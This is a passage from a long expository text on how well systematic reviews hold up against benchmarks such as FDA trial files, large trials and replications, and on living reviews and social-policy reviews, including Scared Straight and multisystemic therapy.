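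Stating the reasons for a rating also doesn't show whether reviewers mark down results they dislike, and these agreement studies measured only how often raters differ. The direct test would be to give some raters the trial reports with the results removed and compare their ratings with those of raters who saw the full reports. *Blinded versus unblinded assessments of risk of bias in studies*, a Cochrane review of such comparisons, leaves the best approach unclear and suggests that blinding may not be worth the time and money. That is probably right for an ordinary review, but blinding looks easier to justify on a subject like salt, where the reviewers have spent decades on one side or the other.

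## Reviews compared with regulators' records, large trials and replications

Researchers test whether a review is right by comparing it with a benchmark, an answer to the same question from a source other than the reviewers. Drug regulators' records can serve as a benchmark because they include the results of some trials that companies never published. A very large trial can measure a treatment's effect precisely enough to check an average of small trials. In psychology, dozens of laboratories sometimes repeat one experiment under a shared protocol and report the result whatever it is.

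Each benchmark has a weakness. Regulators have files on drugs that companies want to sell, but nothing on most surgery or teaching methods. A large trial may enrol healthier patients than the small trials did, or give a different dose. A replication tests one version of an experiment, which may not suit everyone who takes part. When a review and a benchmark disagree, either may be wrong, or they may have measured different things.

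### Antidepressants in the FDA's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to register every trial they intend to use in support of a new drug, along with the planned analysis, and then submit the results. The FDA therefore has the results of disappointing trials even if the company never publishes them. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA files on 74 trials with 12,564 patients to check the literature on 12 antidepressants. To find the matching articles, they searched PubMed and Cochrane's register of trials, read the reference lists of reviews, and then sent the manufacturers certified letters with a deadline for replying.

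| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. In the 11 trials that appeared positive despite the FDA's judgment, the drug had not done significantly better than placebo on the planned main outcome. The articles presented another result as the main one, and nine omitted the planned outcome.

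The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. In the FDA's data, the trials that were later published had an average effect size of 0.37. Non-publication therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the gap, and flattering reports of the published trials account for the other 0.04.

A systematic reviewer who found every journal article would still have got an effect size of 0.41. Extracting data by a fixed list would not have helped much either, because nine articles did not contain the number the reviewer needed. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, so the literature exaggerated a real effect.

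Reviewers often check for missing trials with a funnel plot, which sets each trial's result against its precision. If small trials with poor results have gone unpublished, one side of the funnel looks empty. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* reports that the funnel plots of the published antidepressant trials showed no asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs. The likely reason is that trials went unpublished because of their results and not their size, which left no gap in the plots. In Turner's data, the median published trial had 153 patients and the median unpublished one had 146.

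The bias also distorted comparisons between drugs. Switching from published to FDA data cut the estimated effect of fluoxetine (Prozac) by 10% and that of nefazodone by 41%. All the fluoxetine trials had been published, so its 10% drop came entirely from how the articles reported them.

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants with 30 trials. Of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, seven (47%) appeared in journals as negative, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. The journal articles inflated the effect size by 0.05, half as much as before, and not at all when the team counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The team credits trial registration and a change in attitudes,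 but four drugs are a small sample, and companies had reason to be careful with antidepressants after 2008.

The published evidence on other drugs may have been less biased to begin with. According to *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, companies left four of 24 antipsychotic trials (17%) unpublished, and the average drug effect in journals was only slightly higher than in the FDA's records. Three of the unpublished trials failed to show that the drug beat placebo, and in the fourth it did worse than a rival drug.

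### Oseltamivir and the clinical study reports

Governments stockpiled oseltamivir (Tamiflu) in case of an influenza pandemic. For oseltamivir's effect on complications, Cochrane's 2006 review of this class of drugs relied on an analysis of ten trials sponsored by the manufacturer, Roche. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, when the Cochrane team tried to check that analysis for an update, Roche at first declined to supply the data and then sent a selection of files. The reviewers concluded that their earlier evidence on complications "may be unreliable".

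Jefferson, Jones and colleagues then changed their source. For *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), they set out to work from regulators' comments and clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of trials that companies write for regulators. They used journals mainly to check that they had not missed any trials run by someone other than the manufacturers. This reversed the usual order of a systematic review and was possible only because the reports had become available.

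Critics disputed the result, mainly over which patients to analyse, as *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes. The Cochrane team counted everyone assigned to the drug and found that it shortened symptoms by less than 24 hours. A later meta-analysis, which Roche funded through an unrestricted grant, also looked separately at patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza and found that the drug shortened their symptoms by about a day. Patients with similar symptoms but no confirmed influenza did not benefit.

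The two estimates are compatible. If the drug shortens illness by 24 hours in infected patients and has no effect in the others, and two-thirds of the patients in a trial are infected, the average reduction is 16 hours. The lower figure applies to doctors who prescribe on symptoms alone, and the higher figure applies to those who test first. Better access to the data removed the doubt about missing trials, but the reviewers still had to choose which patients to count.

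*Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a 2023 review, used unpublished Roche reports from an open database run by the *British Medical Journal*. Reviewers have no comparable database for most treatments.

### Large trials

The streptokinase trials suggested that pooling small trials could give the right answer years early, but the heart-attack treatment that Egger and Davey Smith wrote about in 1995 suggested that it could also give the wrong one. In 1997 Jacques LeLorier and colleagues compared meta-analyses with later large trials on the same questions. The results disagreed often enough to worry doctors who relied on meta-analyses.

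Critics replied that much of this disagreement came from how LeLorier's team had counted it. The team had compared whether the meta-analysis and the trial each found a significant benefit. Suppose that a drug works, and that a meta-analysis and a later trial each have an 80% chance of finding a significant benefit. Only one of them will find it 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if neither is flawed. A fairer test is whether the two estimates of the drug's effect differ by more than chance would explain.

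*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, from 2024, compares the results of very large trials with those of smaller trials in 35 meta-analyses. For each meta-analysis, it calculates the ratio between the two groups' odds ratios, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). The two groups differed significantly at the 5% level in two of the 35 cases, both concerning heart drugs, and chance alone would produce one or two such differences. The ratios also varied no more than chance would predict, so the average of 1.00 is unlikely to result from smaller trials exaggerating some effects and understating others.

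This is the most reassuring result for systematic reviews of medical treatments, but it tests the small trials, not the reviewers. Sponsors also fund very large trials mainly when the disease is common and the outcome is easy to count, such as death or a heart attack. The antidepressant trials measured mood on rating scales, where investigators had more outcomes to choose from.

### Replications in psychology

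Meta-analyses in psychology do much worse against their benchmark. In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019) compared 15 meta-analyses with preregistered replications that groups of laboratories had run on the same topics. The estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 cases, and the meta-analytic effect was on average almost three times as large as the replication effect.

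Kvarven and colleagues also tried three ways of correcting the meta-analyses for publication bias:

- **Trim-and-fill** looks for a lopsided funnel plot and adds imaginary studies to balance it.
- **PET-PEESE** fits a line through the studies' effects and standard errors, and reads off the effect that a study with no error at all would find.
- **A selection model** estimates how much less likely non-significant results were to be published, and gives them more weight to make up for it.

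None of the three methods brought the meta-analyses much closer to the replications. *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* describes a newer method that averages 36 models, some assuming no bias and others assuming different kinds, and gives more weight to the models that predict the data better. On the same 15 topics, it had the lowest average bias of all the methods tested. It was also overly cautious, giving inconclusive results for six of the eight topics in which the replication had found a significant effect.

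A second example in the same article shows how much a correction depends on its assumptions. Nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem appeared to show that people can sense the future. An early version of the averaging method found strong evidence for the effect, with an estimate of 0.149. Adding more selection models reduced the estimate to 0.097, averaging PET and PEESE models instead gave 0.013, and combining all the models gave 0.038. Most scientists are confident that the true effect is zero, but reviewers who pool studies of an ordinary treatment have no such expectation to help them choose a correction.

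Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the 15 pairs and objected to blaming the gap on publication bias. They first point out that meta-analyses with larger effects did tend to have larger replication effects (a correlation of 0.72), so the literature was not worthless. The line they fitted is:

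replication effect = 0.80 × meta-analytic effect − 0.18

By this line, a meta-analytic effect of 0.40 is nearly three times as large as the corresponding replication effect (0.14), but an effect of 0.80 is less than twice as large (0.46). It is therefore a poor rule to assume that any single meta-analysis overstates the effect threefold, and small pooled effects deserve the most suspicion. The line is only a rough guide because it is fitted to 15 points.

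Lewis and colleagues' main argument is a worst-case test. They excluded every study that had found a significant effect in the expected direction, assuming that publication bias might explain them all, and pooled the rest. Across the 13 topics where they could do this, the average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in eight the estimate was still larger than the replication's. They conclude that publication bias, however severe, probably cannot account for the whole gap.

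The test is less severe than it sounds because it assumes that publication depends on whether a result is significant but not otherwise on its size. If researchers tried several analyses, or if journals accepted non-significant studies only when they were close to significance, estimates from the remaining studies would also be inflated.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that the replications may differ from the published experiments. In one of the 15 topics, people imagine talking to a member of another social group and then say whether they would do so in real life. The published studies chose a group that suited the local setting, while 34 of the 35 replication sites, spread over nine countries, asked people to imagine talking to a Muslim. Lewis and a colleague also repeated an experiment on how people learn categories and got an effect of 0.17, against 1.49 in the original. The effect rose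 to 0.71 after they removed small differences in method over four more attempts.

Such differences surely matter sometimes, but anyone whose finding fails to replicate can blame them afterwards. Lewis and colleagues accept that this explanation needs to be tested directly. Even in their own example, the best replication found less than half the original effect.

Researchers have started to use the gap between meta-analyses and replications to predict replication results. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, forecast what each laboratory in a replication would find before looking at the results. In one of their test cases, a meta-analysis of 34 studies had found an effect size of 0.67 for infants' preference for baby talk, and 67 laboratories later found 0.35. Li and colleagues assumed a degree of bias based on other research instead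 of estimating it from the meta-analysis itself. This improved the forecasts, but the actual results still fell outside the forecast ranges more often than they should have.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to the rest of psychology. An analysis from 2022 concluded that publication bias causes only minimal overestimation on average. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2023) replied with *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects*.

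### Reviews that drug companies paid for

In 2006 Anders Jørgensen and colleagues compared Cochrane reviews with other meta-analyses of the same drugs for the same diseases, some of which the manufacturers had supported. The industry-supported reviews were significantly more likely than the Cochrane reviews to recommend the drug without reservation, although their estimates of its effect were similar on average.

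Pairing reviews by drug matters because companies may simply pay for reviews of better drugs. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, a 2008 follow-up, matched reviews less closely. In it, 40% of industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Most industry-supported reviews also did not describe how well the trials concealed allocation, blinded patients or prevented dropout.

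Cochrane does not allow industry to support its reviews, so its reviewers had less reason to favour the drug. This makes a Cochrane review a useful benchmark here, though not a perfect one, as the oseltamivir case shows. The pattern suggests that the rules of a systematic review constrain its numbers better than its conclusions. For example, a migraine specialist could correctly report a pooled effect of 0.4 attacks and still call it "an important advance".

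### Ivermectin and trials that may not be real

Reviewers who pool trials assume that the trials took place as described. During the COVID-19 pandemic, reviewers pooled small trials of ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, and some found that it greatly reduced deaths. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* examines one of these reviews, by a team led by Pierre Kory. The review included one of the largest ivermectin trials at the time, which had reported that the drug cut deaths by more than 90%.

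The site that had posted the trial later withdrew it, at first citing ethical concerns, and a formal investigation followed. Kory's team could not have known this when they wrote the review. They then published a new analysis without the trial and said their results had hardly changed. But they had also added three other studies and dropped one without telling readers, so readers could not tell from their letter how removing the trial alone had affected the results.

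The figures in *Ivermectin under scrutiny* show how much the answer depended on the weaker trials. They cover ten randomised trials with 3,472 patients. The original gives the results as logarithms, which the table converts into odds ratios:

| Trials pooled | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.52 |
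| High risk of bias | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.63 |

Taken together, the trials seem to show that ivermectin halves the odds of death. The sounder trials show no clear benefit, though their confidence interval is too wide to rule one out. Omitting a single trial changed the overall result substantially.

Some of the benefit may have been real but unrelated to the virus. Ivermectin kills *Strongyloides*, a worm that is common in some of the countries where the trials took place, and the steroids that doctors give for severe COVID-19 can make a worm infection dangerous. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* pooled 12 trials with 3,901 patients, leaving out those suspected of fraud. The drug's apparent effect on deaths varied with how common the worm was locally, with no evidence of a benefit where it was rare. The estimates rest on few deaths, but worm infections could also explain why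 honest trials disagreed.

In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) supplemented the usual RoB 2 ratings with checks of the raw data, where they could get it, to catch fabricated trials. They rated one of the four included trials as potentially fraudulent, two as at high risk of bias and one as raising some concerns.

Methodologists have since turned checks of this kind into tools such as TRACT and INSPECT-SR. Reviewers use them to look for retractions and expressions of concern, missing ethical approval or registration, implausibly fast recruitment, and impossible numbers. Some of these checks need only arithmetic. For example, if a trial counts whole days in intensive care for 15 patients, the average can't be 2.35 days, because totals of 35 and 36 days give averages of 2.33 and 2.40.

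Trustworthiness screening gives reviewers another reason to exclude a trial, and they may inspect a trial more closely if its results are unwelcome. The usual defence is to choose the checks in the protocol and run them on every trial. Whether a hospital recruited its patients suspiciously fast is much more a matter of opinion than whether a reported average is impossible. Honest researchers in poorer countries may also be less able to produce old paperwork.

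### Narrative reviews against the same benchmarks

These studies compared pooled results or published trials with a benchmark, but they did not also collect experts' narrative reviews of the same questions. They can show that systematic reviews are sometimes wrong, but not that they are wrong less often than narrative reviews. *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* compares matched pairs of reviews, but both reviews in each pair are meta-analyses. In the dust mite comparison, the benchmark was itself a Cochrane review.

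The Harvard study of heart-attack treatments comes closest to the missing test, because later trials confirmed the pooled streptokinase estimate that the experts had been slow to accept.

Publication bias affects an expert's choice of trials as well as a systematic review, because both draw on the same journals, so it is no reason to prefer the expert. Someone who picked six published antidepressant trials would have been choosing from a set in which 94% looked positive, and any preference of his own would have added to that bias. But where nearly all published trials are favourable, his selection can do little further harm, and a systematic review may be hardly more accurate than he is. Searching for every trial should help most where unfavourable trials have been published but are easy to leave out, as with the dust mite trials.

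Researchers could test this by listing questions that very large trials have since answered and collecting the systematic and narrative reviews published in the years before each trial. Many narrative reviews give no estimate of the effect, so researchers would have to compare recommendations, as the Harvard team did. Someone who did not know the trial's result would have to classify the recommendations.

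## How fast reviews go out of date, and living reviews

A systematic review is complete only up to the date of its last search, so someone who relies on it five years later sees only part of the evidence. The reviewers did not choose that part for its results, but a cut-off date can still favour one side. For the pneumococcal vaccines that Hutchison studied, a perfect search for trials in adults at the end of 1979 would have found only favourable results, though most later trials did not support the vaccines. Clinical trials with significant results also tend to be published sooner than others, as Bugajska, Hild and colleagues (2025) point out in *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, so the early evidence on a treatment may well be too favourable.

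### A hundred reviews and their signals

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Kaveh Shojania and his colleagues studied 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005 that were indexed in *ACP Journal Club*, a digest of research for doctors. Each review pooled randomised or quasi-randomised trials of a drug, device or procedure, with a median of 13 studies and 2,663 participants per review. The team then looked for signals, meaning later evidence that gave a reason to update a review.

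In *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) set out two kinds of signal that a review needs updating. To find quantitative signals, they added the new trials to the old meta-analysis. They recorded a signal if the result for a primary outcome or for mortality became statistically significant or stopped being so, or if the effect changed by at least half, such as from a 30% reduction in deaths to a 10% reduction. They ignored a change in significance if both p-values lay between 0.04 and 0.06.

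To find qualitative signals, they compared the review's wording with that of newer meta-analyses, guidelines, textbooks and important trials. They placed each conclusion on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" to "definitely ineffective" and counted a move of one step or more as a signal. New evidence of harm, a clearly better rival treatment, or an important caveat about who benefits also counted.

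The team reported the results as a survival curve, which shows how the share of reviews without a signal fell over time. The median survival, the time by which half of the reviews had received a signal, was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). Signals appeared within two years of publication for 23% of the reviews and within one year for 15%, and 7% already had one on the day they were published.

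These figures roughly fit a steady rate of loss. If 12% of the surviving reviews went out of date every year, 22% would be out of date after two years and half after 5.5. A new review therefore has no safe period. Among reviews still current at any given time, those on cardiovascular topics were 2.7 times as likely as others to receive a signal, and those whose original trials had disagreed were 2.15 times as likely.

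The definition of a signal was fairly generous. It included a p-value that moved from 0.03 to 0.07, which should lead few doctors to change a prescription, and a better rival drug, even if the original finding still stood. The sample also came from a digest of research that matters to doctors, and new trials are probably more frequent in the areas it covers than elsewhere. The 5.5 years are best read as the time until someone had reason to look at the review again, and many of the old conclusions may still have been right. In very active fields, the time may be shorter. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years.

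### How old a review is when it appears

Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, followed 195 reviews in PROSPERO from their registered start to publication and found that they took a mean of 67 weeks, with a range from 6 to 186. The true mean is probably higher, because PROSPERO had been open for less than three and a half years when they searched it, so the slowest reviews could not yet have finished.

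Cochrane reviews take longer. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 25.7 months between protocol and review. Of 8,137 protocols, 72% had led to a review. Bugajska's team found that reviewers of animal studies expected to need about 7 months to submit an article but took 11.5, and that only 51% of the registered protocols led to a published review.

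The date of a review's last search matters more to readers than the date of its protocol. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* (Beller, Chen and colleagues, 2013) examined 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011 and found a median of 8.0 months between the last search and publication. About one review in ten took more than 18 months. Only 47% of the abstracts gave the search date, so many readers would have needed the full article to find out how old the evidence was.

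The delay between search and publication varies widely by field. *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* gives a median of 20 months for reviews of social programmes, and *Are COVID-19 systematic reviews up to date and can we tell?* gives 91 days for reviews of the pandemic. More than four in ten abstracts of the pandemic reviews left out the search date.

Cochrane requires a review's search to be run within the 12 months before publication and prefers six months, while the AMSTAR 2 checklist accepts 24 months. In *Publication lag in interventional, RCT-based meta-analyses within top-tier general medical journals*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider the existing figures on publication delay largely outdated, and they have published a plan to measure it in reviews from 2023 to 2025.

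Of the 8,477 Cochrane reviews that Li's team counted, 64.3% had never been updated, although some were too recent to need it. Among those that had been updated, the median interval between versions was 57.2 months. At the steady rate above, about 45% of reviews would have received a signal by then. Li's team warns that a review that has not been updated may still be current, because there may have been no new trials.

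### How a living review works

A living review is meant to close these gaps. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, advise starting one only if the question is a priority for decision-makers and the evidence is uncertain or changing quickly. They describe the steps from their own review of people who caught COVID-19 without symptoms:

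1. The team writes a protocol that states how often it will update the review and when it will stop. It records any change in a new version of the protocol before starting the next update.
2. A program repeats the search on a schedule. Heron's program ran weekly and returned 100 to 200 new records each time.
3. Reviewers screen the new records, extract the data and rate the risk of bias as in any other review. Heron's team recruited 20 volunteers, who each promised at least three hours a month.
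4. The team publishes a new version, either at fixed intervals or when new evidence would change the conclusions, and links it to the earlier versions.

Teams can also adjust how often they search. The protocol *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* planned weekly searches from April 2020 and monthly committee meetings to discuss whether searching every week was still necessary.

Repeatedly updating a review raises the chance of a false positive, as in cumulative meta-analysis. If a treatment has no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% after ten tests and 32% after 50, which is about a year of weekly tests. One remedy, included in the COVID-19 protocol, is Trial Sequential Analysis. It sets a very strict threshold for significance while the trials have few patients in total and relaxes it as the total approaches the number needed to settle the question.

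Heron and colleagues treat such corrections as optional because decision-makers seldom rely on statistical significance alone. That may be too relaxed if doctors and journalists treat each new version as news. Few teams, however, have updated often enough for this to become a serious problem. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* surveyed 76 living reviews and found a median of two publications each, sometimes including the protocol. Testing twice gives a false-positive rate of about 8%.

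A living review's stopping rule needs as much care as the threshold, because a team that can stop at any time can stop when the latest version suits it. Some COVID-19 teams decided in advance which month they would stop. Heron's team planned to stop once its estimates were stable and unlikely to change, or once the question no longer mattered. The *British Medical Journal* gives a living review two years, after which editors and authors decide whether to continue.

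### The record during and after COVID-19

Heron and colleagues found 97 living reviews on COVID-19 by November 2022, and only 34 of them (35%) had been updated even once. The share updated was highest among the earliest reviews, at seven of the nine from the first half of 2020, compared with seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021. No team had clearly announced that its review had ended. Several teams had also duplicated one another's work. For example, four reviews covered the accuracy of rapid antigen tests.

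The workload helps to explain this. Heron's first search, in March 2020, returned 89 records to screen, and the fourth, in February 2021, returned 4,213. The core team of seven could not keep up, so it recruited volunteers. It also narrowed the question by dropping small studies of single families and studies of hospital patients. The studies also disagreed more with each update, and from the fifth version on the team stopped giving a pooled estimate.

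Cochrane's own living reviews did somewhat better. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, found 25 reviews, of which 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once and four more than once. Six teams had planned an update every four to six months, and one kept to that schedule.

The researchers then compared the 16 treatment and prevention reviews still labelled as living in June 2023 with a list of randomised trials from Australia's living guidelines for COVID-19, which are national recommendations updated as trials appear. The reviews had accounted for 122 of the 241 trials that fitted their criteria. That is a recall of about 51%, far below the 93% that Bramer's team got from searching just Embase and Medline.

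Only one of the 119 missing trials, a preprint with 64 participants, was available before the review's last search, so poor searching does not explain the omissions. Another 49 came out between the review's submission and its publication, and 69, with more than 22,000 participants in total, came out after its latest version.

It is less clear whether the missing trials mattered. Most of the review authors De Silva interviewed thought their conclusions still held, but nobody reran the meta-analyses to check. Of the 12 reviews with updates, six reported changed conclusions, two reported no change, and four did not say. Teams that wait for a change before publishing an update will report many changes, so these figures do not show that the other reviews were wrong.

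Teams stopped updating their reviews because funding ended, clinicians went back to their normal jobs, or the drugs no longer mattered to doctors. One team retired its review because new studies kept repeating the faults of the old ones. These reasons come from interviews with only six authors, but those six had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews.

Editors also slowed down. Of the versions with known dates, 18 of the 19 submitted before October 2021 appeared within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later did. One author complained that by the time an update appeared, her team was already working on the next.

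Some of these reviews remained living in name only, and De Silva and colleagues call them "zombie" reviews. All three writers support living reviews, and two helped write Cochrane's guidance on them, so their criticism carries some weight.

### Where living reviews stood in 2025 and 2026

Cochrane has continued to produce living reviews. An extension of the PRISMA checklist for living reviews came out in November 2024, and in its methods report of September 2026 Cochrane announced that its handbook will soon include a chapter on them, about six years after many Cochrane authors began writing them for the pandemic. De Silva and colleagues point to Cochrane's review of electronic cigarettes for quitting smoking as a good example. The review team searches every month and lists any new studies in the version history before adding them to the next full update.

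Readers of other reviews get less help. In 2016 Cochrane proposed labelling every review "Up to date", "Update pending" or "No update planned", with a reason, but never used the labels. According to De Silva and colleagues, authors in 2025 still had no simple way to show in the Cochrane Library that they had retired a living review. But Cochrane has given authors and editors a framework for deciding when a review needs an update.

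### Updating only when the conclusion could change

That framework reflects an alternative that takes less work: watching for new trials continually but rewriting the review only when they could change its conclusion. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier research in which only 3% to 9% of updated Cochrane reviews had changed their results and conclusions, and suggests that frequent updates may waste resources. This can be consistent with Shojania's 57 signals in 100 reviews, because many signals would not reverse a conclusion and Cochrane used to aim for an update every two years whether or not anyone had run an important trial.

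Reviewers can often tell from a trial's size whether it could change the pooled effect much. The three migraine trials in the earlier example had weights of 0.25, 1 and 4 and gave a pooled effect of about 0.4 attacks. If a fourth trial, as small as trial A, finds that the drug prevents 4 attacks, the pooled effect rises only to about 0.5. If the fourth trial is instead as large as trial C and finds 2 attacks, the effect rises to about 1.1. A team could therefore agree in its protocol to update once the new trials together reach, say, half the weight of the old ones. This rule takes account of many small trials adding up, and the team can apply it without looking at the results. If the decision depended on whether the new results "matter", reviewers could put off including an unwelcome trial.

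The saving is limited, because someone still has to search and screen. Three years after one review of animal studies of nerve pain, there were 11,000 new publications to check. Surveillance can also fall behind. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a test on 24 reviews. The team had a backlog, and by the time it checked the reviews, their last searches were 11 to 62 months old. Automation may reduce the work of searching and screening.

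For most questions, updating a review only when its conclusion could change seems better, provided that the team publishes the date of its latest search and a list of the trials waiting for inclusion. During the pandemic, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a short alert when new trials left a living review's conclusions unchanged and a full update when the trials changed them. Cochrane's review of the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid had a public spreadsheet of what its team had found since publication. The other 19 COVID-19 reviews that Cochrane still listed as living in June 2023 had nothing similar, so their readers could not tell a review that needed no update from one that nobody was maintaining.

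## Systematic reviews in social policy and the critics of the method

People who review social programmes usually have too few trials, unlike the COVID-19 reviewers, who had more new ones than they could keep up with. There may be only a handful of trials on a question about crime prevention or child protection, most of them small and some decades old, but officials still want an answer.

The Campbell Collaboration is the main organisation for such reviews. Its 80 founders, many of them from Cochrane, first met in London in 1999, according to NHS Wales' *The Campbell Collection*. The first formal meeting, in Philadelphia in 2000, drew 85 people from 13 countries. The organisation is named after Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who, as Bryn Mawr College's *People Thinking* recounts, had imagined an "experimenting society" that would test its policies and learn from the results.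 Its reviewers began with education, crime and justice, and social welfare. They now also cover fields including disability, ageing, international development and climate, according to WordDisk's *Campbell Collaboration*.

Governments also set up their own bodies. *Collaboration with the Campbell Collaboration*, a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, reports that England's education ministry backed the EPPI Centre at London's Institute of Education in 2000. The EPPI Centre's *History of Systematic Reviews* traces the centre to a database of education and welfare evaluations that Ann Oakley began in 1992. The US Department of Education opened the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to tell schools which teaching programmes are backed by good evidence, and the British government launched a network of What Works centres in 2013.

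### Why social programmes are harder to review

Randomised trials are scarce in social policy. The criminologist Anthony Petrosino looked for every randomised experiment on reducing crime between 1945 and 1993. He searched 29 journals by hand, had information specialists search 18 databases, and wrote to more than 200 researchers and 100 research centres. He found just over 300 experiments across all types of crime programme. By comparison, medical researchers ran 33 trials of a single drug, intravenous streptokinase.

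The studies are also scattered. Embase and Medline together hold most drug trials, but an evaluation of a youth programme may be in a criminology, psychology or education database, or only in the files of a state corrections department.

Two social programmes with the same name may have little in common, whereas a drug is much the same wherever a doctor prescribes it. A programme's results also depend on what the comparison group gets. Patients on a placebo get no active drug in any country, but teenagers who aren't given a new family therapy get whatever local services offer, which may be a lot or almost nothing.

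### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began telling visiting teenagers about rape and murder in prison, hoping to frighten them away from crime. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after a visit. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme, known as Scared Straight after the film. It was cheap, and it gave prisoners a way to do some good.

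The film had no comparison group. James Finckenauer, who tested the New Jersey programme, randomly assigned 82 young people to the visits or to no visits. Within six months, 41% of those who went had committed new offences, compared with 11% of those who did not. So 89% of the untreated group stayed out of trouble for twice as long as the film had followed its delinquents. Some of Finckenauer's subjects had no record, so the comparison with the film is loose, but it makes the film's 94% look much less impressive.

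Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, searched for all the trials of prison visits. They found nine, published between 1967 and 1992, with 946 participants. In some trials prisoners shouted at the teenagers, while in others they ran a five-hour educational session. Seven trials reported how many in each group reoffended. Only two of these found a significant difference, so a reviewer who simply counted significant results would have concluded that the visits had no effect. The pooled odds ratio was 1.72, meaning that the odds of reoffending were higher among those who took part. If 40 in 100 young people would reoffend without the programme, that ratio implies about 53 in 100 with it.

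Two of the trials had serious faults. In New Jersey, only eight of the 11 agencies that referred children had assigned them correctly, and a Michigan trial had dropped everyone who failed to turn up. Petrosino and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without these two trials.

| Trials pooled | Odds ratio for reoffending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.72 | 1.13 to 2.62 |
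| Without New Jersey | 1.47 | 1.03 to 2.11 |
| Without the Michigan trial | 1.96 | 1.25 to 3.08 |
| Without either | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.58 |

The result is more robust than many in medicine, but the trials behind it are not. The reports of seven of the nine trials did not describe how participants were randomised. Two of the reviewers disclosed that they had already published an article reporting that the visits did harm.

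The systematic method added less here than is usually claimed. In 1997, a University of Maryland review of more than 500 crime prevention evaluations listed Scared Straight among the programmes that do not work, and the US Surgeon General's report on youth violence reached the same conclusion in 2001. Experts had read the trials fairly, while the promoters relied on the film. Pooling the trials showed that the visits probably do harm, which most of the trials were too small to establish alone.

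The visits continued after the review. In 2003 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to offer prison tours, and the film's producer, Arnold Shapiro, later made a television series that became the highest-rated in its channel's history. Shapiro objects that all the trials date from 1992 or earlier and that the programme has changed since. Petrosino and colleagues reply that results did not improve between 1967 and 1983, but those results are not evidence about a programme that changed later. A better reply is that their search, which ran to the end of 2011, found no trial of the newer version, and anyone who sends children to it ought to provide one. Campus Safety's *DOJ* reports that the US Justice Department discourages funding for such programmes.

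### Multisystemic therapy

Unlike with Scared Straight, experts and a systematic review disagreed about multisystemic therapy. Therapists make home visits to the families of teenagers with serious behaviour problems, are on call day and night, and work with the teenagers' schools and friends as well as their parents. Several US government agencies had endorsed the therapy as a model programme. In 2005 Julia Littell, a social work researcher at Bryn Mawr College, and two colleagues published a systematic review of eight trials. They found no significant overall effect on any of 21 outcomes.

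Littell then asked why other reviewers had been so positive about the therapy. Her *Evidence-based or Biased?* (2008) examined 37 earlier reviews. Only eight stated their inclusion criteria, nine had run a systematic search, and none met the standards for a systematic review. Twenty-five supported the therapy without apparent reservation, and three mentioned negative or null results in their conclusions.

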